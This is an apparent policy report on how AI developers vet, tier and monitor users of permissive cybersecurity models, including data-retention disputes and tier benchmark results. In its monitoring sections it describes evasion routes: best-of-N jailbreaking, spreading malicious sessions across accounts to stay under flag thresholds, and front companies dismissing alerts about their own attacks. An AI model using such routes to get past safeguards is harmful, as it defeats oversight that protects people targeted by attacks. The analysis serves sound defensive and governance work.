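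Some of the delay is normal. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between Garrity's September and November analyses, so many maintainers may have had little time. But the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in that period. Anthropic acknowledged in May that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, was, for example, spending hours a day on AI-generated security reports in April, and called many of them really good. By November, he had received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34. He found that 19 were not flaws and confirmed six as low severity. One project is a small sample, and curl may have fewer serious flaws left than most. Still, each false report took time he could have spent on a real one.

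Outsiders also had difficulty checking the results during the pilot. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because a description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Its ledger partly solves this problem. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the description that doesn't reveal the flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. But the ledger helps only if Anthropic keeps it current. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, pointed out that the company published the ledger on 22 May and did not update it until about the start of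 September.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI let individuals apply for Trusted Access for Cyber from the beginning. It launched the program on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said publicly that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was acting as a precaution (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents the pilot as a response to the dual-use problem, in which safeguards against attackers also hinder defenders. OpenAI offered fewer interruptions to people who verified their identity. Individuals could do this by photographing a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Teams that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10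 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added more tiers, with the highest giving access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes this model as more permissive and able to analyse finished software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that some partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate requests. This early feedback seems to have influenced the product.

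An OpenAI researcher told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's approach did differ from Anthropic's, but by less than it appears from the number of users, because most of the thousands would get OpenAI's existing models with fewer interruptions. Like Anthropic, OpenAI chose who got its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which went first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Applicants had to fill in an extra form.

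The April announcement gives no figures on what programme members found, how often safeguards still blocked them or whether any misused the models. It does report that Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool, had contributed to fixing over 3,000 high or critical flaws. Counting repairs is a better measure than counting discoveries, but Codex Security is a separate product, so the figure doesn't show whether trusted access worked.

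### A checklist for a pilot

A pilot can inform the next decision only if the developer chooses in advance what it wants to learn. The table lists what a plan should cover and shows how much of it each company published in its main announcements about the programme.

| Item | What to settle before starting | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the developer need to know before admitting more people? | Published in general terms: how to help defenders secure critical software | Published in general terms: how to reduce needless blocks while preventing misuse |
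| Participants | Who can join, and how do they differ from later users? | Partly published: criterion and eleven partners, but not most other names | Partly published: kinds of user and planned numbers |
| Length | When will the developer review the results, and when does the pilot end? | Partly published: a report within 90 days, but no end date | Not published |
| Measures | How will it count benefits, misuse and wrongly blocked requests? | Partly published: flaws found and some repairs, but no misuse figures | Not published |
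| Moving on | What result would justify wider access? | Partly published: stronger safeguards before general release, but no standard for them | Partly published: more verification for higher tiers, but no target for the pilot |
| Stopping | What result would pause or end the pilot? | Not published | Not published |

The lack of a standard for moving from a limited to a general release mattered in June. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release required highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may have finished its safeguards and tests in that week, but outsiders had no published standard to check them against.

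A usable condition can be simple. For example, a developer could commit to admitting 500 more organisations if partners fix at least half of the serious flaws within 60 days, and to pausing if an intruder takes over any partner's account. People could dispute the numbers, but the developer could not quietly change them after seeing the results.

### Why vetted partners say little about later misuse

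Even a well-planned pilot has selection bias, meaning its participants differ from later users in ways that affect the result. Glasswing's partners were mostly organisations that many others depend on, with security staff and a reputation to lose. They used the model largely on their own code and had little reason to attack anyone else. One would expect no misuse from them even if the model were very dangerous in other hands.

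A limited release also has too few participants to rule out rare misuse. Suppose 200 organisations use a model for several months and none misuses it. If they were a random sample of future users, and the developer would have noticed any misuse, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of future users would misuse the model. At a misuse rate of 1.5%, the chance of seeing no cases among 200 users is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber capabilities. Among 200,000 users, a rate of 1.5% would mean 3,000 misusers. Partners chosen for their importance are not a random sample, so the pilot does not support even the 1.5% limit.

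Partners' use also does little to test safeguards, because someone who can openly ask for a working exploit has no need to look for a jailbreak. Two months of Glasswing could not have revealed the bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, because the weakness was in safeguards that Anthropic had built for the public version. In April, Anthropic had planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. This exposes them to ordinary users at lower risk, although attackers may try harder once the safeguards protect a stronger model. A developer can also pay people to attack the safeguards, or include ordinary customers in the pilot, as Anthropic did when it first let Claude work in a web browser.

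The same bias can make the benefits look larger than they will be for later users. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, while open-source maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by late May. Anthropic says this is because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. As access widens, more of the users will lack a security team to deal with the flaws the model finds.

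Finally, people outside the partner organisations might also misuse a model during a pilot. Unauthorised users got access to Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting it to chosen organisations. Each new partner, however trustworthy, adds staff, suppliers and accounts through which an outsider might get in.

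## Verifying applicants and assigning them to tiers

AI developers ask most customers for very little before giving them access. A customer who wants to build an app through the API opens an account, adds a payment method and starts with low limits on spending and on requests per minute. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised those limits through numbered usage tiers as a customer pays more, and OpenAI has also counted the time since the first payment. In 2025 OpenAI added organisation verification, which required someone from the customer's organisation to show a government ID before it could use some newer models.

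Usage limits mainly protect the developer from unpaid bills and overloaded computers. They also slow down a person who opens accounts with stolen cards, since each new account starts with the lowest limits. But a criminal group can pay its bills on time, so the developer can learn little about a customer's purpose from a good payment record. Organisation verification attaches a name to the account, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another account. The developer needs an application from the customer to find out whether they have a good reason to ask for a working exploit.

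### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's verified-access programme for security work has three tiers, which include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but differ in which requests the cybersecurity safeguards allow. The table gives the rules on Anthropic's help page at the start of December 2026. A red team is a group that imitates attackers to test an organisation's defences, and penetration testing is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission.

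| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
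| Account needed | Any paid plan or an API account | Enterprise plan or API account | Enterprise plan or API account |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Many security workers need none of these, because anyone can use the public models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. Anthropic suggests that people apply only if its safeguards block their work.

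Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Red Team users still face automatic blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security. A customer who needs to go further must apply for Specialized Access, show that it has authority to test the systems involved, and list the activities it needs that Red Team Access would not allow. Anthropic reviews these applications jointly with the US government.

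Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. An electricity supplier that investigates intrusions into its office network needs only Defense Access, but a team that tests the grid's control systems by attacking them might need Specialized Access.

Approval covers only cybersecurity. An approved penetration tester who asks Claude about viruses that infect people is still subject to the standard biology safeguards. Anthropic verifies life-science organisations separately, because a record of reporting software flaws is no evidence that someone can be trusted with questions about pathogens.

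### What applicants have to prove

Every applicant first proves who they are. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. One of its account administrators applies for everyone, and approval does not carry over to the organisation's other accounts.

Applicants for Defense Access then describe their security work and accept the terms. Applicants for Red Team Access must also provide evidence that they do this kind of work, and the evidence required depends on the type of organisation.

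A company's in-house red team has to document the company's security programme, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It also has to name its leader, give its rough size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It has to show its skill through certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams have to provide much the same evidence, except for the documents on the security programme.

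A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation, membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or a recent credit in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws). A CVE credit is good evidence of skill and shows that the firm has reported at least one flaw properly, but it doesn't show what the firm does with flaws it doesn't report.

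Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. It usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot, both of which an applicant can easily fake. Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval.

Applicants must also attest to security controls, which become stricter with each tier:

- Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, and API keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 the second proof must resist phishing, as a physical security key does because a fake login page cannot capture it. Long-lived API keys will no longer work.
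- Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins. It adds company email accounts, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff.
- Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login system and centrally managed devices with protection against malicious software.

Most of these controls make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account. The background checks are aimed at insiders, and the limits on network traffic help stop an agent from reaching systems outside the test. Anthropic can check some of these controls much better than others. Its Console, the website where customers manage API accounts, keeps a group of users inactive until their settings meet the tier's requirements. But Anthropic has no comparable way to confirm that a firm ran its background checks, so it relies on the firm's word.

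The instructions on API keys also conflict. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to attest that they replace their keys every seven days, but its setup steps require them to turn API keys off. A customer that turns them off will satisfy both rules.

### Giving access to particular people

After approval for Defense Access, most organisations still have to choose who gets it. In the Console, an administrator gives it to a workspace, a section of the account with its own members and settings. On an Enterprise plan, the administrator gives it to a role, such as "incident responder". The smaller Team plans don't allow this choice, so every user gets access.

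Limiting special access to the teams that need it matters most in a large company. Suppose a bank has 3,000 staff using Claude and a red team of 20. If the bank gives Red Team Access only to a workspace for those 20, someone who steals a cashier's login still faces the ordinary safeguards. Anthropic advises customers to give each team the lowest tier that covers its work, and to give most employees no special access. In the two higher tiers, a customer may add only members of the team named in its application.

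Every account administrator counts toward the limits of 75 and 25 users. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A bank with 20 testers and 60 administrators would have 80 users and could lose access in the middle of a test. The rule gives large customers a reason to have fewer administrators, which also leaves fewer powerful accounts for someone to steal.

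### A small firm applies

Tallow Security is an invented firm of nine people, six of whom do penetration testing. It registered as a business three years ago and has no formal accreditation. One tester has a recent CVE credit in her own name, but Anthropic asks for one in the firm's name. Tallow therefore uses the route for smaller firms, which requires a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, and recent proof of work for a client.

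The firm gathers its registration record, two certificates that Anthropic can look up with the issuer, and a test report from August with the client's details blacked out. Its website calls it "Tallow Labs", but the name on the evidence has to match the applicant's, so the firm adds its registered name to the site. It also gets security keys for all six testers and checks that it meets the other controls.

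An administrator applies from Tallow's Console account on Monday 7 December and chooses business verification. Individual verification would have limited the firm to Defense Access at most. If Anthropic meets its targets, Tallow receives Defense Access on 9 December, while the Red Team review continues until 21 December or later.

In the meantime, Tallow sets up a new workspace, because Anthropic doesn't allow special access in the default one. Tallow's scripts can use API keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December. The firm therefore moves to workload identity federation, in which its server proves its identity to Anthropic and receives a short-lived digital credential. The firm then stores no permanent key, and a thief who copies the credential has little time to use it.

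When Red Team Access arrives, the administrator creates a second workspace for the six testers. The founder and the office manager also take up places because they are administrators of the account, so the firm is using eight of its 75. The office manager was not on the team named in the application and does not need attack tools, so Tallow removes her administrator rights, leaving seven places in use.

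Tallow earns its living by testing other people's systems, but it still can't use its new Red Team Access for paying clients. Both tiers cover only independent research and work on the firm's own systems, and client work needs a separate approval.

### How Daybreak Blue and Red compare

OpenAI's Daybreak also separates defensive from offensive work, but a customer's tier affects both which models the customer can use and how often they refuse. The table is based on OpenAI's help page from the end of November 2026.

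| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Reviewing code, sorting reported flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents, checking fixes | Advanced authorised security testing and controlled research into flaws |
| Who may apply | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Organisations |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
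| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the customer's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Models trained for cybersecurity | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

A Blue customer often has to choose between a newer model and a more permissive one. A defender who wants help with malicious software can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals or GPT-6.2 Sol with the safeguards that apply to the public. What a defender can do with Blue approval therefore depends on the model. Anthropic's approach is simpler for customers, who get its newest models in every tier, but it relies more on safeguards that can distinguish between kinds of security work.

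OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off by default. An administrator makes them available to particular users or projects, and the user then turns them on for a request. An engineer can use them to take apart a virus, then return to the standard safeguards for other work. This should reduce accidents, although someone who intends harm will turn them on.

OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and set up at least two secure ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key. They can no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message, so a thief can't get in by tricking the owner into revealing a password. However, a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. Organisations have separate rules, and under the earlier GPT-5.5 programme, OpenAI let them attest that their company login system resisted phishing.

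Anthropic is clearer than OpenAI about what counts as evidence. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security skills, planned work and identity, and it also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. An honest applicant could fall short on this last criterion because few people depend on its software. OpenAI also says that buying a contract does not guarantee access, which at least prevents rich customers from avoiding the checks simply by paying.

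### Testing the tiers with Opus 5.5

Anthropic tested whether its tiers make a difference by giving Claude Opus 5.5 a set of simulated cyberattacks called CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular. As Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains, the model has to plan and carry out an attack in several stages, on a simulated network with realistic software and defences. For example, it may have to work out which stolen password opens which machine, or deceive a simulated employee. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents and keeps them private so that a model cannot have learned the answers in training.

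Anthropic attempted each of 10 challenges five times under each access level's safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports the result without safeguards.

| Level of access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
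| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The large differences between the first three levels are very unlikely to be due to chance. The exact percentages are much less certain because the 50 attempts are clustered, with five at each challenge. If Opus 5.5 is good at one challenge, it will probably succeed on most of its five attempts, so the fifth attempt adds less information than an attempt at a new challenge would.

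A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number at each challenge, and ρ measures how alike the results within a challenge are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0, the 50 attempts are all independent, and the 95% margin of error around 68% is about 13 percentage points either way. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about 17 independent attempts, and the margin is 22 points. If ρ is 1, they count as only 10, and the margin is about 29 points. The true success rate on other challenges of this kind could therefore be well above or below 68%.

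The same caution applies to the near-identical results for Red Team Access and for no safeguards. No whole number of successes in 50 attempts gives 67.6%, so Anthropic must have used a different number of attempts or calculated the figure differently. Even if both figures came from 50 independent attempts each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 points, so the success rates alone can't rule out a moderate effect from the Red Team safeguards.

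The absence of blocks is more direct evidence that these safeguards did nothing on this test, but it too comes from only 10 challenges. If the safeguards would block about 26% of all such challenges, there would still be a roughly 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) that they would block none of the 10 chosen.

Under Defense Access, all four attempts that were not blocked succeeded. If all four were at the same challenge, the safeguards may have a gap for one type of attack and work well against the other nine. If they were spread over four challenges, a determined user might get through by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 20 attempts would give about an 81% chance of at least one success. However, the user would probably also trigger many blocks, which could alert Anthropic.

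According to ETV Bharat, the results make Anthropic confident that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results partly support this for Defense Access, since the safeguards stopped most attacks while still allowing defensive work. For Red Team Access, they show that customers can do the work they applied to do, but provide no evidence that allowing it is safe, because a criminal using an approved account could expect the same 68%.

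The remaining Red Team safeguards may still block activity this benchmark doesn't measure, such as attacks on safety systems. But for an ordinary break-in, Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Red. Irregular acknowledges that its simulations can't fully reproduce the people and defences in a real network, so success in the test doesn't mean a real attack would work.

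### What checking identity can achieve

An identity check establishes who is applying. This has some value even if the developer learns nothing else, because a person who has shown a passport has more to lose from misusing the model than an anonymous user does. The developer can ban that person rather than just one of their accounts, and investigators have a name to start from.

Red Team Access requires more evidence, which makes it harder to pose as a security firm. A fraudster applying through the route for smaller firms would need a business at least a year old, two people with real certifications and a convincing report on recent work. An ordinary thief is unlikely to go to this trouble. A state intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could meet these requirements or buy a small firm that already does.

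Neither kind of check shows what an approved person will do later. A tester with a clean record can quarrel with an employer, run into debt or accept a bribe. An honest tester can also mistype an address and attack a company that never agreed to a test. When in-house and government red teams apply, Anthropic asks them to confirm that someone authorises each test in advance, but the test may take place months later.

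The customer's own systems can prevent some of these mistakes. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argues that customers need to see what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach. He points out that this enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". If a firm's network only allows connections to the client's test machines, an agent given a mistyped address can't connect to a machine outside that list. These limits work against accidents and straying agents, but much less well against a dishonest administrator who can change the network's settings.

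### Who is shut out

Checks that make fraud harder also exclude honest people who lack the right documents. Some people who find and report serious flaws work alone, but independent researchers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access. OpenAI no longer takes applications from individuals for Daybreak Red, although a few may have access as an exception.

Setting up a company may not help freelancers much. Anthropic's route for smaller firms requires at least two certified testers, so a freelancer with no employees would instead need an accreditation or a CVE credit in the company's name. A new firm with several good testers also needs that kind of proof or has to wait a year.

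An organisation can also fail because of where it works and whom it works for. In its October list of reasons for refusing an organisation, Anthropic said it considers the local legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, since a government that can order a local firm to cooperate could use the firm's account. But these factors count against a firm regardless of its own conduct, and the firm can do little to change them.

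Verification mistakes are harder to correct with some developers than with others. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff could not explain individual results. Around the same time, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Without a right of appeal, a wrongly rejected researcher has to rely on the developer to notice its own error.

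Delays can also shut people out. Goller says that the staff who responded to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, couldn't use frontier models during the incident, and that Daybreak Blue solves this problem. But it helps only organisations that have already been approved. Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a company while an attacker is copying its files, so a security team that may need these models in an emergency has to apply beforehand.

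## Monitoring approved users

An AI developer learns from the approval process who will use a permissive model and why they asked for it, but it has to monitor their use to learn what they do with it. Monitoring matters more for approved users than for the public because the developer has turned off some of the safeguards that would otherwise stop a harmful request for them.

### From one request to a closed account

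Suppose a thief steals a laptop that is still signed in to the account of a tester at Tallow Security, the invented firm from the previous section. Tallow has Red Team Access, so the thief can ask for attack tools. The developer has several chances to notice.

First, a classifier reads each request separately, fast enough to stop an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI, for example, can hold back a response to a suspicious user while it runs further checks, and it sends nothing if the response doesn't pass. But the thief starts by asking for a program that exploits a published flaw, and Tallow's testers ask for such programs too, so nothing in that request distinguishes the thief from a tester.

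The developer can see how requests follow one another by looking at a whole session. A thief might ask for an exploit, then for a way to copy a customer database, then for a way to delete the server's logs. A security tester might need any one of these, but together they suggest theft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A single version may look like an awkwardly worded question. When the user is an agent, the session also includes its actions, which need their own controls.

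An account's history covers weeks of use, so the developer can compare today's activity with that customer's normal use. Tallow's testers have always worked from one city on the firm's own machines, but the thief using their login is working at night on a hospital's machines. Stolen logins are hard to detect without this comparison, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A careful attacker may spread the work over several accounts, so the developer also has to look for links between accounts.

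A human reviewer can add information that isn't in the traffic. For example, a reviewer can open Tallow's application, see that its approval covers only its own systems, and ask the firm whether it knows about the hospital. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. For serious cases, a team of investigators also uses public sources and outside partners to work out who is behind an account, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains. Anthropic uses their findings to improve its classifiers, so a similar attack may fail at the first request.

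Sanctions usually start small. If an organisation repeatedly sends GPT-5 high-risk requests, for now mainly in biology and chemistry, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. In cybersecurity, it temporarily suspends access once suspicious activity passes a threshold, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still adjusting these systems and may occasionally flag legitimate research. It gives no figure for the threshold, which makes it harder for attackers to stay just below it but also means honest customers don't know how much activity will trigger a suspension.

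### Finding the user behind a request

A model developer often can't tell which person sent a request. A company that sells a coding assistant may send requests from 50,000 users through one API account, so the developer sees a single customer. OpenAI therefore recommends that such companies attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a code that stays the same for each user without revealing who they are, such as a hash of their email address.

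If an organisation sends user identifiers, OpenAI can suspend a single user after a human review and warnings; otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. Companies that pass requests on to several model developers use the same method. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to send identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter, a similar service, warns that requests without an identifier all share one identity, so a block that one user triggers can affect the customer's entire account.

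The method relies on the company that issues the codes. A blocked user can return under a new email address unless the company prevents it, and a dishonest company could spread its own misuse over thousands of invented users. OpenAI discourages this by warning that repeated violations can cause the whole organisation to lose access. It also says that it currently can't unblock a code after blocking it for a clear violation. A user blocked by mistake would therefore need a new code, as would a guilty user trying to return.

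### Why most flags are wrong

Most flags, like most of a classifier's blocks, fall on harmless users, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 90 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,089 flags are correct. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours.

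Catching more of the malicious sessions barely increases the share of flags that are correct. Even if a detector caught all 100, only 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% of harmless sessions would help more, but would only raise that share to about 8%.

Combining flags by account helps much more. Suppose the sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and all 100 malicious sessions come from five of those accounts. The developer reviews only accounts with at least four flagged sessions. A malicious account would have 18 on average and would almost certainly qualify. If false flags occur at random, the chance that a harmless account qualifies is

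P(4 or more flags) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 3

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k sessions out of 20. This comes to about 0.00004, or roughly two of the 49,995 harmless accounts. Reviewers would open about seven accounts and find that five were malicious.

In practice, however, the detector repeatedly flags the same harmless users, such as analysts whose ordinary work involves malicious software. Suppose 200 of the harmless accounts belong to security teams, and half of their sessions trigger the detector. Nearly all 200 would qualify for review, and the five malicious accounts would again be hard to find.

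Knowing the customer helps here. If the developer has verified 190 of those teams and can set aside flags on activity that fits their approved work, about 17 accounts remain, five of them malicious. But if the developer ignores everything an approved account does, a thief like the one at Tallow benefits, so the developer has to compare the activity with the particular work it approved. That is easier if the application named a team and described its tasks.

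An attacker can also evade the count by running one malicious session on each of 100 accounts, almost none of which would reach four flags. The developer could still catch the attacker by linking the accounts, for example through a shared payment card.

### The conflict with confidentiality

Comparing sessions over several weeks requires records, but many firms insist on zero data retention. A model developer can act on repeated flags without keeping the text that caused them, and OpenAI limits access for zero-retention customers whose suspicious activity passes a threshold. But its staff can't read what the user asked, so they can't check whether a flag was a false alarm or run a better detector over past sessions.

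OpenAI partly compensates for this by also blocking individual suspicious requests from zero-retention customers. Decisions based on a single request are the least reliable, so honest customers who insist on confidentiality are likely to be blocked by mistake more often.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists all versions from 5 to 5.2. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or has to keep it by law. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated, and they could not opt out. Businesses could keep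 zero retention only by using older models.

Anthropic had predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

According to Anthropic, customers generally accepted the case for monitoring, but many objected to Anthropic holding and reading the data. Rules in their industries limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Customers may also have to notify every client and update contracts when they add another company that stores such data.

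Anthropic replied that it never trains on business data without explicit permission, and that some attacks are visible only across many requests and accounts. This answers the worry that Anthropic might exploit the data, but it doesn't solve the legal problem, because a bank that may not show a document to outsiders breaks the rule by sharing it, even if the outsider never misuses it.

In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exemption from its data retention requirement. Thirty-day retention remained the default, and the exemption covered only customers' internal business applications, so the change was narrower than the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. Anthropic still runs its classifiers on exempt traffic and can withdraw the exemption, for instance after misuse.

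Members of the Cyber Verification Program also have to accept data retention, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use all the programme's models internally with zero retention. This seems risky for the higher tiers. An exempt red team faces few blocks and leaves no transcripts with Anthropic, so if someone took over its account, investigators would have little evidence to examine.

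### Keeping the records with the customer

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. After the model answers a request, the text moves to cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer holds the encryption keys. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy. This is called "zero retention", although the customer must still store the text for 30 days.

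Anthropic's software scans the stored text for patterns such as work on cyberattacks or signs of a stolen login. According to Metz, the cloud provider runs it in occasional 15-minute scans. When the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, a report that gives the type of harm and the flagged transcripts' reference numbers but not their text. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes how the customer's security staff look up the transcripts, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't read the conversations.

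The system has been in public beta since 23 November 2026. It runs on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and is due to come to Microsoft Foundry, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). It was not yet generally available at the start of December, and verified access on Amazon Bedrock still largely depended on it.

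OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August, while Anthropic's rule was still causing complaints. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company learns only the category and severity of an alert. It can use these to decide on a sanction, and a customer who appeals can choose to share the conversation. By late November, OpenAI listed the system as an option for customers approved for zero retention.

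| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Nowhere with Anthropic after processing | No one at Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage, for 30 days | The customer's staff |
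| OpenAI's default for the API | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

Letting customers review their own alerts should work well when an outsider has stolen a login. A bank's security staff can ask a colleague whether a strange session was theirs, and may settle in minutes what would take Anthropic days. The bank needs enough people to do this, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

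Sending alerts to the customer works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company would receive the alert about its own attack and could report that it was a drill. Anthropic would have only the alert, not the transcripts, so it could not check this claim. Both developers therefore still depend on the checks made before approval to keep untrustworthy organisations out of these arrangements.

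OpenAI can end zero retention on a model for a particular customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. Customers approved for Trusted Access or Daybreak need separate permission for zero retention. OpenAI may also further restrict its more permissive models where it can see less of the user and the request, including under zero retention and on some outside platforms, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a Locked-Down AI Model for Cyber Defense*.

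These limits may become harder to apply. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide a customer's text from OpenAI even while the model processes it. Any monitoring would then have to work without OpenAI seeing the text.

### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only cases with enough detail to analyse, so the total was higher. Automated safeguards and investigators both helped find the accounts. Of these, 560 had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, while only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network after breaking in.

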